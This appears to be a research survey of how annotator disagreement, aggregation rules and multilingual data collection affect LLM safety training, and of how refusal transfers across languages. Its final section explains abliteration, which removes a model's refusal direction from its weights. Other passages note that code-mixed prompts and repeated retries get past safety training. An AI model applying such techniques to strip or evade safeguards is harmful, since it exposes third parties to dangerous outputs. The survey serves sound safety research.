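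In the first experiment, the researchers trained separate models on equal amounts of data from the two groups in each comparison. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. Training on toxicity ratings did not produce a significant difference between groups in emotional awareness, and training on emotional awareness ratings did not produce one in toxicity.

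These results show that a model can learn a group's judgments, but they don't show that one group's data is better. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original answers, so models trained on their ratings may have learned a broader concept of it. GPT-4o-mini may have a narrower concept, closer to that of white or liberal participants. To test this, the researchers would need people from each group to rate the trained models.

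### Does keeping disagreement make a model safer?

Another experiment compared five aggregation rules. In the table, the number of ratings follows from the number of answers and how often annotators agreed.

| Rule | Ratings left after aggregation | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
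| One annotator's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority vote did, and they conclude that disagreement is a useful safety signal. But keeping every rating also left three times as much training data as majority vote. Full consensus did worst, and it left about a twentieth as much data as keeping every rating. The researchers used datasets of equal size to compare demographic groups and training algorithms, but they do not report doing so for the aggregation rules, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference.

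Comparing averaging with majority vote is fairer because both leave one rating per answer. Averaging did clearly better, but majority vote had little chance to work here. There is no majority when two annotators disagree or when three choose three different points on the scale, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Three people choosing among five points at random would all differ 48 per cent of the time. So the "majority" was often just one annotator's rating, which probably explains why the two rules had similar results. A fair test of majority vote would need many more annotators per answer.

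Averaging also did nearly as well as keeping every rating, although an average of 3 can mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. This suggests that the benefit comes mostly from using all the annotators' ratings to get a steadier score, and less from showing the model that people disagree. Averaging may be enough for a developer who only wants to reduce toxicity.

It is also unclear how the researchers made the training pairs. DPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, but participants rated answers one at a time. According to the supplement, the higher-rated answer in each pair became the chosen one. The researchers don't explain how they matched ratings from different people or handled prompts with only one rated answer. If a lenient annotator rated one answer and a harsh annotator rated the other, the pair might reflect a difference between the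 annotators rather than the answers. Averaging over several people would reduce this problem, which is another possible reason why averaging did well.

### Rating scales and training algorithms

Ali and colleagues also tested whether a finer rating scale helps. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two, so the five-point scale was about 22 per cent more effective than the binary one. But the researchers made the shorter scales by merging points on the original one, and the binary version left out every neutral rating. Some of its disadvantage could therefore come from having less data. The result supports collecting detailed ratings when they cost little extra, but it can't show how annotators would behave if they had only two options.

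In the last experiment, the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. This gap doesn't show that GRPO is generally worse. GRPO trains on new answers that the model writes, and although the researchers based its rewards on human ratings, their supplement doesn't explain how they scored answers that no human had seen. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with diverse candidates, GRPO did about as well as DPO at teaching traditional and survival values.

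Adding emotional awareness also made safety training less effective than DPO on toxicity ratings alone, which had reduced toxicity by 0.243. More surprisingly, training only on ratings of emotional awareness reduced toxicity by about 0.146, nearly as much as training on majority votes about toxicity. An uncensored model seems to become less toxic when trained on almost any kind of better-rated answer. The starting models had a lot of room to improve, so these effects may be much smaller on a model that already has safety training.

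Another limitation is the judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments matched those of two experts 85 per cent of the time on average in a check of 50 answers. That is reasonable for measuring large drops in toxicity but less reassuring for differences of 0.03 to 0.05 between groups. Although the participants had rated helpfulness, none of the experiments measured helpfulness or over-refusal after training, so they would not reveal a model that scored very well on toxicity by politely refusing every request. All the prompts were about gender, so the best rule could be different for questions about medicine, weapons or fraud.

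### What a choice between two answers leaves out

An annotator's choice shows which answer they prefer but not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. When the developer trains the chatbot on everyone's choices, it stops mentioning the grant. Most users benefit a little, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

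Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 per cent gain 10 (invented figures). Mentioning it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units on average, but users would vote against it by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often, a standard reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the others. With only these two answers to compare, the model would therefore prefer the one that leaves out the grant. If annotators could report their benefit as a number, an ordinary regression would recover the average benefit instead. The researchers also point out that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do, to move the model closer to what they want.

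Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this missing information can cost. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and define

distortion = best possible average utility / average utility of the trained model

A distortion of 2 means that users get half the benefit they could have had. The distortion of a training method is its worst result over all possible populations. Each person in their model chooses according to Bradley–Terry, with a number b for how consistently people pick the answer they value more. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with the β in DPO.) If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

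(b/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵇ) / (1 − e⁻ᵇ)

This equals 1.08 when b is 1 and 2.53 when b is 5, so more consistent annotators make the problem worse. People who choose a little randomly are more likely to go against their preference when it is weak, so the pattern of their choices gives some information about how strongly they feel. That information is lost when people are perfectly consistent, because they pick their favourite every time, however little they care.

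For example, let b be 5, and suppose a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining users value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50 to 50, because the strong preferences of a few people offset the weak preferences of many. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, but no amount of data from single comparisons would reveal this difference.

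For large b, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice the lowest possible. It can grow exponentially with b when training also penalizes the language model for drifting from the starting model. The reward model is then most accurate on answers that annotators compared often, but the penalty may leave the language model choosing between answers they rarely compared. Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. NLHF looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons.

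That doesn't solve the problem in the two-group example. With only two answers and no drift penalty, NLHF always picks the refusal, because 62 per cent prefer it. The distortion results are also worst cases for a single prompt, so they don't show how often real datasets come close to them.

### Predicting a range of scores or a jury's verdict

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one simple version, each answer's score follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, the chance that A beats B is

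P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

A large spread s means that an answer's score depends on something missing from the data, such as who is judging or what they care about. The researchers tried their method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons without telling the model which set each comparison came from, and it identified answers on which the two goals conflicted. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, exploit this conflict by making a harmful answer look helpful. Penalizing answers with a large spread made the reward model much less likely to prefer a jailbroken answer.

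The same caution can hurt a minority. With the invented Pell Grant figures, mentioning the grant has a mean score of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation, the score falls to −3.2 and the useful information is lost again. The spread is also hard to interpret, because careless work and value disagreement can both widen it. The 62 per cent in the two-group example is consistent with either a small difference and little spread or a large difference and a lot of spread, so the model needs other comparisons to tell them apart.

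*Jury Learning* (2022) keeps track of who disagrees. The system learns to predict how individual annotators would label a text, and the developer then chooses what kinds of people should be on a jury. For a simple jury with n(A) members from group A and n(B) from group B, the expected share in favour of refusing in the earlier example would be

(0.9 × n(A) + 0.2 × n(B)) / (n(A) + n(B))

In a jury of twelve with six members from each group, 55 per cent would favour refusing. With four members from group A and eight from group B, only 43 per cent would. Every method of combining judgments involves choosing how much weight each group gets, but with a jury the developer has to state that choice.

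In a test on toxicity detection, people who used the system chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, as a jury that matched the annotators of a large existing dataset. Using these juries changed the classifier's decision on 14 per cent of items. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. The experiment tested a classifier, so it doesn't show what would happen if a jury's verdicts were used as the reward in training a language model. The predictions would be least reliable for groups with few annotators, which are often the groups a developer wants to add to the jury.

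### Giving priority to the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses a different principle. It learns a separate reward for each group and trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

maximise over models: (lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the starting model)

In the two-group example, suppose each group gives its less preferred answer a score of 0. Group A then gives the refusal 2.20, and group B gives the direct answer 1.39. Without the penalty, the best model refuses 39 per cent of the time, giving each group an average score of 0.85. Training on pooled data would have pushed the model towards always refusing, leaving group B with 0.

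Group size no longer matters, so a large majority can't outvote a small group. But the result depends on how scores compare between groups, which can't be determined from preference comparisons. If half of group B clicked at random, its score for the direct answer would fall from 1.39 to 0.62. The model would then have to give the direct answer more often to bring group B up to group A's level, and would refuse only 22 per cent of the time, so careless annotators would have increased their group's influence. The developer also has to decide which groups count. Some systems instead require approval from opposed political groups, a rule designed mainly for political questions.

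*MPO* (2025) compares the max-min rule with the more common weighted sum, in which the developer gives each reward a weight and the weights add up to 1. A weighted sum is easier to adjust, but the result can still go entirely against a small group's preferences. In the example, it would select the refusal every time unless group B's weight was above about 0.61.

### Different answers for different users

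If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, it can give different groups different answers. Refusing for group A and answering for group B would satisfy 86 per cent of people in the example, compared with 62 per cent if the model always refused. Using a separate model for each group is simple when groups don't overlap, but a real user might be a woman, a Catholic and a nurse. Ten overlapping groups create up to 1,024 combinations, most of which would have very little data.

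*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a way to learn one model for all the groups. The method keeps a preferred mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for the groups they belong to. Whenever a user compares two answers, it updates the mixes for all of that user's groups. With enough data, every group gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss. The guarantee takes longer to reach for small groups, because the error depends on how many sampled users belong to the group.

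Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison from each person for training. Across six overlapping groups, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. That group therefore got about 93 per cent of the benefit of its best single mix, instead of 78 per cent. NLHF, which learns one mix for the whole population, left the worst-off group with less than an untrained mix with all four coffees equally likely, which scored 1.12. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different people, and the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.07 with the new method and 1.36 with NLHF.

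These tests involve choosing from a short list, without fine-tuning a language model and without any harmful answers. A safety system would also need information about users that they may not want to share. It could try to guess their groups from their conversations, but even if it guessed correctly, one in five members of group B in the example would get a direct answer when they wanted a refusal.

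### When one standard should apply to everyone

All these methods treat safety as a matter of preference, which makes little sense for the most severe harms. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the people at risk are third parties, not the annotators or the user. If an answer had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the disaster would do a million times as much harm as the answer did good (invented figures), the expected harm would be 100 times the benefit. The answer would therefore be a bad one even if 80 per cent of group B preferred it.

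Compromise and personalisation also fail against someone trying to misuse the model. If a max-min model refuses 39 per cent of the time, a person who tries five times has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one direct answer. If different groups get different safety rules, an attacker can claim to belong to the group with the loosest ones. To guard against such misuse, a developer needs a single written policy and annotators who apply it consistently.

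One objection to a single standard for severe harms is that somebody still has to decide which harms are severe, and people disagree about that too. *Whose View of Safety?* argues that models should understand diverse and often conflicting values and be steerable towards them, and Ali and colleagues warn that fixed principles can impose the values of a small group of developers. A single standard can also miss harm that only some people recognise, such as an insult that outsiders don't understand. Varied annotators are therefore useful even when the same rule applies to everyone, because they can point out harms before the developer writes the rule.

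This is a good reason to consult more people about the policy, but not to let each group opt out of it. A developer can ban instructions for nerve agents without settling every dispute about offensive jokes. Safe RLHF suggests a way to combine the two approaches, because it separates the reward from the cost. A developer could use one cost model for everyone, based on a written list of severe harms, and let the reward vary between groups for everything else. The developer would also need a strict limit on the cost of each answer, since Safe RLHF limits only the average, which can look acceptable even if a few answers are catastrophic. Cases near the boundary, such as advice on using illegal drugs more safely, would remain difficult. If one group considers such an answer dangerous and another thinks that refusing is more dangerous, the developer should find out what each group expects to happen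 and check that against medical evidence before counting votes.

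## Collecting safety data in several languages

A safety policy that applies to everyone has to work in every language the model's users write in, but most safety data is in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) notes that 78.5 per cent of the datasets in the SafetyPrompts review are in English only. A developer who needs other languages can correct a machine translation of an existing dataset, hire professional translators, or ask native speakers to write new material. Many of the 43 studies reviewed in the paper used machine translation without any correction, which is cheaper than any of these options.

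### What it costs to correct a translation

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in ten widely spoken languages. It has 200 prompts for each of 14 safety issues, mostly from a Chinese test set, with one issue from an English set about everyday physical dangers. Google Translate produced a first version in the other nine languages, and professional translators proofread it twice for 3,000 US dollars in total, or about 12 cents per translated prompt.

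The proofreaders changed 15.5 per cent of the translations in the first round and 3.4 per cent in the second. These two rates allow a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose a share F of the translations was faulty at first and each round caught the same share d of the faults still present:

F × d = 15.5 per cent

F × (1 − d) × d = 3.4 per cent

Dividing the second line by the first gives 1 − d = 0.22, so each round caught about 78 per cent of the faults. About 20 per cent of the machine translations were faulty initially, and about 1 per cent still are. This fits the researchers' own check, in which more than 99 per cent of a random tenth of the data passed. The calculation doesn't count errors that neither proofreader could recognise, such as a slur they didn't know.

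Professional translation from scratch costs far more than proofreading machine translations. At an assumed 10 cents a word and 15 words a prompt, translating XSafety this way would have cost about $38,000. It probably produces fewer errors of meaning, because a professional works from the original sentence, while a proofreader may accept a machine's sentence because it reads well.

Neither method can add a harm that the original dataset left out. Wang and colleagues also removed prompts tied to China, such as one about reducing crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou by improving the "quality" of migrants, and asked the translators to adapt prompts whose harm would not be clear in another culture. Using the same prompts in every language helps researchers compare a model's safety across languages, but these prompts contain few local harms. This gap matters more now that researchers also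 train on such prompts. The method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, takes all its multilingual prompts from XSafety.

### How translation can hide or create a harm

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) gives an example of a harmful prompt translated from Russian: "Is it better to kill myself or kiss a khachik?" In Russian, "khachik" is an insulting name for people from the Caucasus. It is also an Armenian first name, and a machine translator could easily treat it as one here. An English-speaking annotator would then see a question about suicide and someone called Khachik, label it "self-harm", and prefer an answer that gives a crisis line number. If the developer translated that answer back into Russian for training, the model would learn to overlook the ethnic insult.

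Translation can also make a harmless question read as harmful. "How should I pick up a baby?" is a normal question from a new parent, and a natural translation in Spain is "¿Cómo debo coger a un bebé?" In Mexico and Argentina, *coger* commonly means "to have sex with", so the sentence reads as a question about child abuse. A Mexican annotator who marked it unsafe would be right about how it reads in Mexico, but training on that label would teach the model to refuse the same question from parents in Spain.

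Translating a sentence back into the original language is a common check, but it could easily miss both problems, because the name would turn back into the Russian slur and *coger* would turn back into "pick up". A native speaker from the right country would notice either problem immediately.

### Prompts written by native speakers

For the Aya red-teaming dataset, Aakanksha and colleagues at the AI company Cohere paid native speakers to write about 900 prompts in each of eight languages: English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. The prompts were based on a list of harm categories. The annotators translated their own prompts into English and labelled each harm as global or local. A request for help hiring a hitman is a global harm, because people almost everywhere recognise it as harmful. The Russian prompt is a local harm, because a reader needs to know the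 culture to understand what is wrong with it.

The researchers then tested whether such prompts can make a model safer. They took 100 prompts, half global and half local, in each of six languages and had Cohere's model Command R+ write variations of them. Command R+ and a second Cohere model answered these, and GPT-4 picked the better answer to each. This produced 5,457 training examples, in which people had written only the original prompts.

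The researchers used these data to fine-tune Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, safety examples made up 15 per cent of the training data and ordinary requests the rest. The ordinary requests came from an English preference dataset. The researchers translated each request but only the preferred answer to it. Command R+ then wrote a new alternative answer, and GPT-4 chose the better of the two. The original preference may no longer hold, because a clumsy translation can spoil the better answer.

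On a test set of English prompts translated into the other languages, SFT reduced the share of harmful answers by 56.6 per cent, and SFT followed by DPO reduced it by 54.7 per cent. The two models also beat the original on ordinary requests, in 67.4 and 71 per cent of comparisons. DPO without SFT first gave worse results on both measures. On the prompts that native speakers had written, harmful answers fell by 79 per cent in Arabic and 72 per cent in Hindi, but by only 32 per cent in French. (The paper's introduction gives the smallest reduction as 37 per cent.)

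Aakanksha and colleagues also trained models on only one kind of harm. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful. For the original model, the reported reductions imply about 26 per cent on local prompts and 36 per cent on global ones.

| Safety prompts used in training | Method | Tested on local harms | Tested on global harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | SFT | 11.4 | 12.7 |
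| Global only | SFT, then DPO | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | SFT | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| Local only | SFT, then DPO | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | SFT | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Both | SFT, then DPO | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on either kind of harm clearly helps with the other. It is less certain that local prompts are better for training. With DPO, local prompts gave the best result even on global harms, but adding global prompts removed the advantage, which is hard to explain if the local prompts caused it. With SFT alone, results for the three training sets differ by less than two points. The researchers give one result for each setting, and all the variations come from 50 prompts of each kind per language, so a few unusual prompts could have had a large effect.

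Native speakers also judged a sample of the answers. They rated 57 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 31 per cent. After SFT the figures were 26 and 11 per cent, and after SFT and DPO they were 31 and 14 per cent. Training therefore roughly halved harmful answers by either measure, but about twice as many remained as GPT-4 detected.

GPT-4 agreed with the native speakers 67 to 82 per cent of the time, which Aakanksha and colleagues describe as high. Corrected for chance, this corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.4. GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for training, so the model could not learn from the training data to avoid harms that GPT-4 didn't recognise.

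### Volunteers and uneven coverage

Volunteers can write original material in many languages for free, but the developer has little control over which languages they use. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset created by more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote both sides of conversations with an assistant, ranked the answers and rated messages for qualities such as helpfulness and violence. Under the guidelines, they were asked to refuse illegal requests but to give useful warnings about dangerous activities instead of rejecting whole topics. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and about 5 per cent of the messages are synthetic.

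English and Spanish dominate the dataset. The project started among English-speaking open-source developers, and well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised it. Köpf and colleagues report that English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian together account for over 83 per cent of the messages, so the other 30 languages average at most about 900 messages each. In a secondary account, Ziems and colleagues give shares of 50 per cent for English, 20 for German and 10 for Spanish. Those can't be shares of messages in the full dataset, because a 20 per cent share for German would leave at most 80 per cent for the five languages above.

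A dataset in many languages can still come from a narrow group of contributors. A small number of people wrote a large part of this one. Among the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1 per cent were male and the median age was 26. Köpf and colleagues checked their moderation with an automatic toxicity detector, which worked only in the same five languages. Deleted messages scored as more toxic than the ones they kept, but this result is no evidence about moderation in the other languages.

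### Filling templates in 60 languages

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) try to produce local prompts at scale without native writers. They find that well-aligned language models often refuse to translate or adapt harmful prompts, so they remove the harmful words first.

A language model turns a harmful prompt, such as the invented "How do I smuggle a knife into a courthouse?", into the template "How do I smuggle ITEM into VENUE?", which contains nothing dangerous, and translates the template. It then fills the gaps in three ways. A generic harmful version puts back a weapon and a public building. A local version draws on a list of local groups, places and events that a model has drawn up for each language, so a version for Brazil might use a flare and the Maracanã football stadium. A harmless version, meant to reduce over-refusal, might use a sandwich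 and a cinema. Other models check the template, the translation and the filled prompts.

The dataset, MSafeTemp, covers 60 languages for testing and 44 for training. The test prompts come from 200 English originals in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The researchers also expanded 2,500 English prompts from WildGuardMix into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They held back a fifth of the 2,500 originals, with all their variations, for testing too. Only about 97,000 of the 1.8 million prompts, or 5 per cent, are local versions.

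Safety experts who spoke the languages natively or fluently rated prompts 4.43 out of 5 for sounding natural and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 per cent of the "harmless" ones. Some refusals that the researchers count as over-refusal may therefore be reasonable, and some "harmless" training examples may teach a model to answer borderline requests.

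Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on refusals and helpful answers to these prompts, mixed with general instructions, and then applied DPO. The table gives percentages, averaged over languages, on the HarmBench part of the dataset before training, after SFT and after DPO.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 |
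| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 |

These results support the earlier finding from Aya that SFT followed by DPO makes a model safer across languages. They also show a side effect that the Aya experiments didn't track. Olmo refused seven times as many harmless prompts after training as before, even though the training data included harmless examples. The models also lost some general ability. Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 84.0 to 68.5, which the researchers think may be due to the quality of the general instructions in the mix.

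The Aya prompts have become a much easier test. In 2024, GPT-4 rated 31 per cent of the original Aya 23 model's answers as harmful. The four models above gave unsafe answers to between 0.5 and 2.1 per cent of Aya prompts before any training on MSafeTemp, although the two studies may have used different methods to judge answers. Developers need newer prompts to measure further progress on local harms.

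### Does local data train safer models than translated data?

Neuwinger and colleagues trained on all three kinds of prompt together, so the gains in the table can't be attributed to the local ones. But their tests show that local prompts expose different weaknesses. When they changed only the words in the gaps of a fixed template, local and generic versions produced unsafe answers about equally often, but only 40 to 45 per cent of the harmful requests that worked in at least one version worked in both. A developer who trains and tests only on translated prompts would miss some of these failures.

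Direct comparisons of training data exist mainly for safety classifiers, which filter harmful text but don't write answers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, summarises several. CultureGuard, a classifier trained on 386,000 culturally adapted examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, did better on non-English tests than classifiers trained on translated English data. The developers of LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, found that adding naively translated training data made the classifier worse.

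SEALGuard, which was built for Southeast Asian languages, stopped harmful prompts at a 48 per cent higher rate than LlamaGuard, a classifier designed mainly for English. This is weaker evidence for writing prompts locally, because SEALGuard's 266,000 prompts in nine languages included both local and translated ones. Its advantage could come simply from training in those languages.

Other findings in the review favour translation, if it is good enough. For Hindi, researchers had a large Llama model translate preference data, because ordinary translation software corrupted code, formulas and web addresses. They then filtered out poor translations. After SFT and DPO, 40,000 filtered examples worked as well as or better than 200,000 unfiltered ones. A developer might therefore gain more from checking a fifth of the data than from translating the rest. However, the experiment concerned alignment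 in general and had no locally written data for comparison. In another study, for most low-resource languages, translating a text into English and then classifying it worked better than using a multilingual classifier.

The evidence for local data is therefore fairly good for classifiers but mostly indirect for models that answer users. To test it properly, researchers would train one copy of a model on translated data and another on the same amount of native-written data, produce the answers in both datasets the same way, and have native speakers judge the results. Until then, it seems sensible to use corrected translations for global harms, where the meaning usually survives translation, and to have native writers focus on local harms.

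### What makes local collection difficult

Finding native speakers who understand a safety policy and are willing to read disturbing material is slow and expensive. Even the human check of MSafeTemp used only one or two experts per language. With a single annotator, a developer can't measure agreement or tell a harsh annotator from a harmful set of prompts. Having a second person label even 50 of the same items would reveal the worst misunderstandings.

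Preference comparisons are particularly hard to collect because they require two suitable answers and a qualified judge. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one alternative for Singlish, the mixed English spoken in Singapore. Researchers there combined supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which can learn from single answers marked good or bad, and reduced toxicity by 99 per cent.

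A single language label can also cover varieties that differ widely. Krasnodębska and colleagues counted 111 languages in the datasets they reviewed, but they had to combine regional varieties, such as Brazilian and European Portuguese, because many papers don't specify which they used. A Spanish word like *coger* can be harmless in one country and vulgar in another, so developers should ask a speaker of each major variety to read the prompts. Coverage is also uneven between languages. Almost 90 per cent of the datasets include at least one of the languages with the most digital resources, while fewer than 8 per cent include any from the group with almost none.

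Many people mix languages within a sentence, and collection tools often treat this as a mistake. OpenAssistant, for example, had a label for messages in a language other than the one specified and sent flagged messages to moderators. This helps against spam, but it can also remove messages written the way people write in Singapore or much of Africa. In an experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, prompts that mixed languages got past the safety training of GPT-3.5 in 67 per cent of cases and of GPT-4 in 40 per cent. Those models are old, but mixed writing still needs its own prompts and annotators, because translating an English dataset into one language at a time won't produce it.

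A policy that someone wrote in English and then translated is the hardest problem to correct later. Its examples come from places the writers know. A rule about dangerous household products might mention bleach but not the toxic local products that, according to a study in the same review, an OpenAI model recommended as safe in Hausa, a major West African language. MSafeTemp has a related weakness because each prompt keeps the harm label of its English original, although Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that naming a local extremist group or slur can make the request more serious.

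Even native writers may follow the English policy too closely. The Aya annotators were given a list of harm categories, which probably made local harms outside the list less likely to appear. A developer could first ask a few people in each country to collect harmful examples without a list, then revise the policy and its translations before the main work begins. If annotators can flag an item as "harmful here, but no rule covers it", the developer can also find gaps that remain after the revision.

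## How far safety training in one language carries over to others

A developer whose safety data is mostly English needs to know how well the model will protect people who write in other languages. By 2023, researchers had found that safety training was less effective in low-resource languages. Newer results are more mixed and depend on the model, the language and what the researchers measured.

### What speakers of each language gain and lose

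Safety training can fail speakers of a language if the model still answers harmful requests in that language or gives worse answers to harmless ones. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured both problems in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared four open models with copies that mostly no longer refuse.

These copies come from a technique called abliteration. It uses the activations, the numbers that a model computes in its layers as it reads a prompt. Subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones gives a vector called the refusal direction. Abliteration then changes the model's weights to remove this direction from what the layers produce. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, an output v becomes v − (r·v)r. This needs no new training data, which could itself affect some languages more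 than others. The two measures are

safety gain = (% of unsafe answers from the copy) − (% of unsafe answers from the original)

safety cost = how often a judge finds the copy's answer more helpful than the original's

To measure over-refusal, the researchers used 1,800 harmless questions that sound alarming, 300 in each of six languages. The questions came from three over-refusal tests, and GPT-4o translated them. GPT-5-mini judged the answers. The researchers measured the gain in safety on a separate set of harmful prompts. The table gives percentages for English, followed by the average for the other five languages.

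| Model | Safety gain | Unsafe answers from the original | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.5 / 20.1 | 7.9 / 13.1 | 50.1 / 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.4 / 59.2 | 6.7 / 5.2 | 28.4 / 39.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.4 / 77.2 | 5.4 / 6.7 | 17.5 / 36.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1 / 69.5 | 6.7 / 7.0 | 57.4 / 47.1 |

A cost below 50 means the judge usually preferred the original, so the figures are more useful for comparing languages than for measuring absolute loss. The cost was clearly higher outside English with Gemma and Qwen2.5, about the same with Llama, and lower with Qwen3. According to the paper's summary, the cost is "consistently" higher for non-English users, but this fits only two of the four models.

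For those two models, the difference seems real. On ordinary requests, it shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so it mostly concerns questions that sound dangerous. About 70 per cent of the difference remained when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. Counting refusals would miss part of the problem, because they explain much of the cost on the hardest of the three tests but little on the other two. On those two, both versions usually answered, and the judge most often preferred one for its practical steps or broader coverage.

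Yoon and colleagues also report that most of the other languages have a double penalty, with a higher cost and a smaller safety gain than English. Their figures show this in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language: three models for Vietnamese, two each for Arabic and Korean, and one each for Chinese and Thai. Some of the differences in safety gain are tiny, such as 1.6 points, or about five prompts, for Gemma in Vietnamese.

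A smaller gain doesn't always mean weaker protection either, because the gain also depends on how often the copy gives unsafe answers. Qwen2.5 has a smaller gain in Thai than in English, yet the original answered 3 per cent of harmful prompts unsafely in Thai and 7 per cent in English. Llama shows the clearest loss of protection, with 8 per cent unsafe answers in English and 16 per cent in Vietnamese. The rate was 9 per cent in Thai, the only one of the five languages that Llama officially supports.

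### Do all languages share one refusal mechanism?

If a model has a single mechanism for refusing, safety training in English could strengthen refusal in every language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports evidence for a single mechanism. The researchers used Google Translate to translate English prompts into 13 other languages, including German and Japanese, and found that all 14 shared the refusal direction. The abliterated copies in the previous study also support this, since removing one direction raised Gemma's rate of unsafe answers to between 82 and 85 per cent in all six languages. Because the researchers changed the model and saw the effect, this is causal evidence that refusal in all six depends on the same mechanism.

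Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a different conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then wrote a localised version of each prompt with the same harmful intent but local wording and references. The researchers fed both versions to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt.

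For each language, they subtracted the average activations for safe prompts from those for harmful ones, then compared the result with the same difference in English:

retained signal = 100 × (d(English) · d(language)) / (d(English) · d(English))

Here d is the difference vector. A value of 100 would mean that translated harmful prompts move the model as far along the English refusal direction as the English prompts do, and 0 would mean that they don't move it along that direction at all. The results cover three models and 12 combinations of model and language. In 11 of these, the literal translations retained less than 10 per cent of the English signal, and in six the value was slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 per cent.

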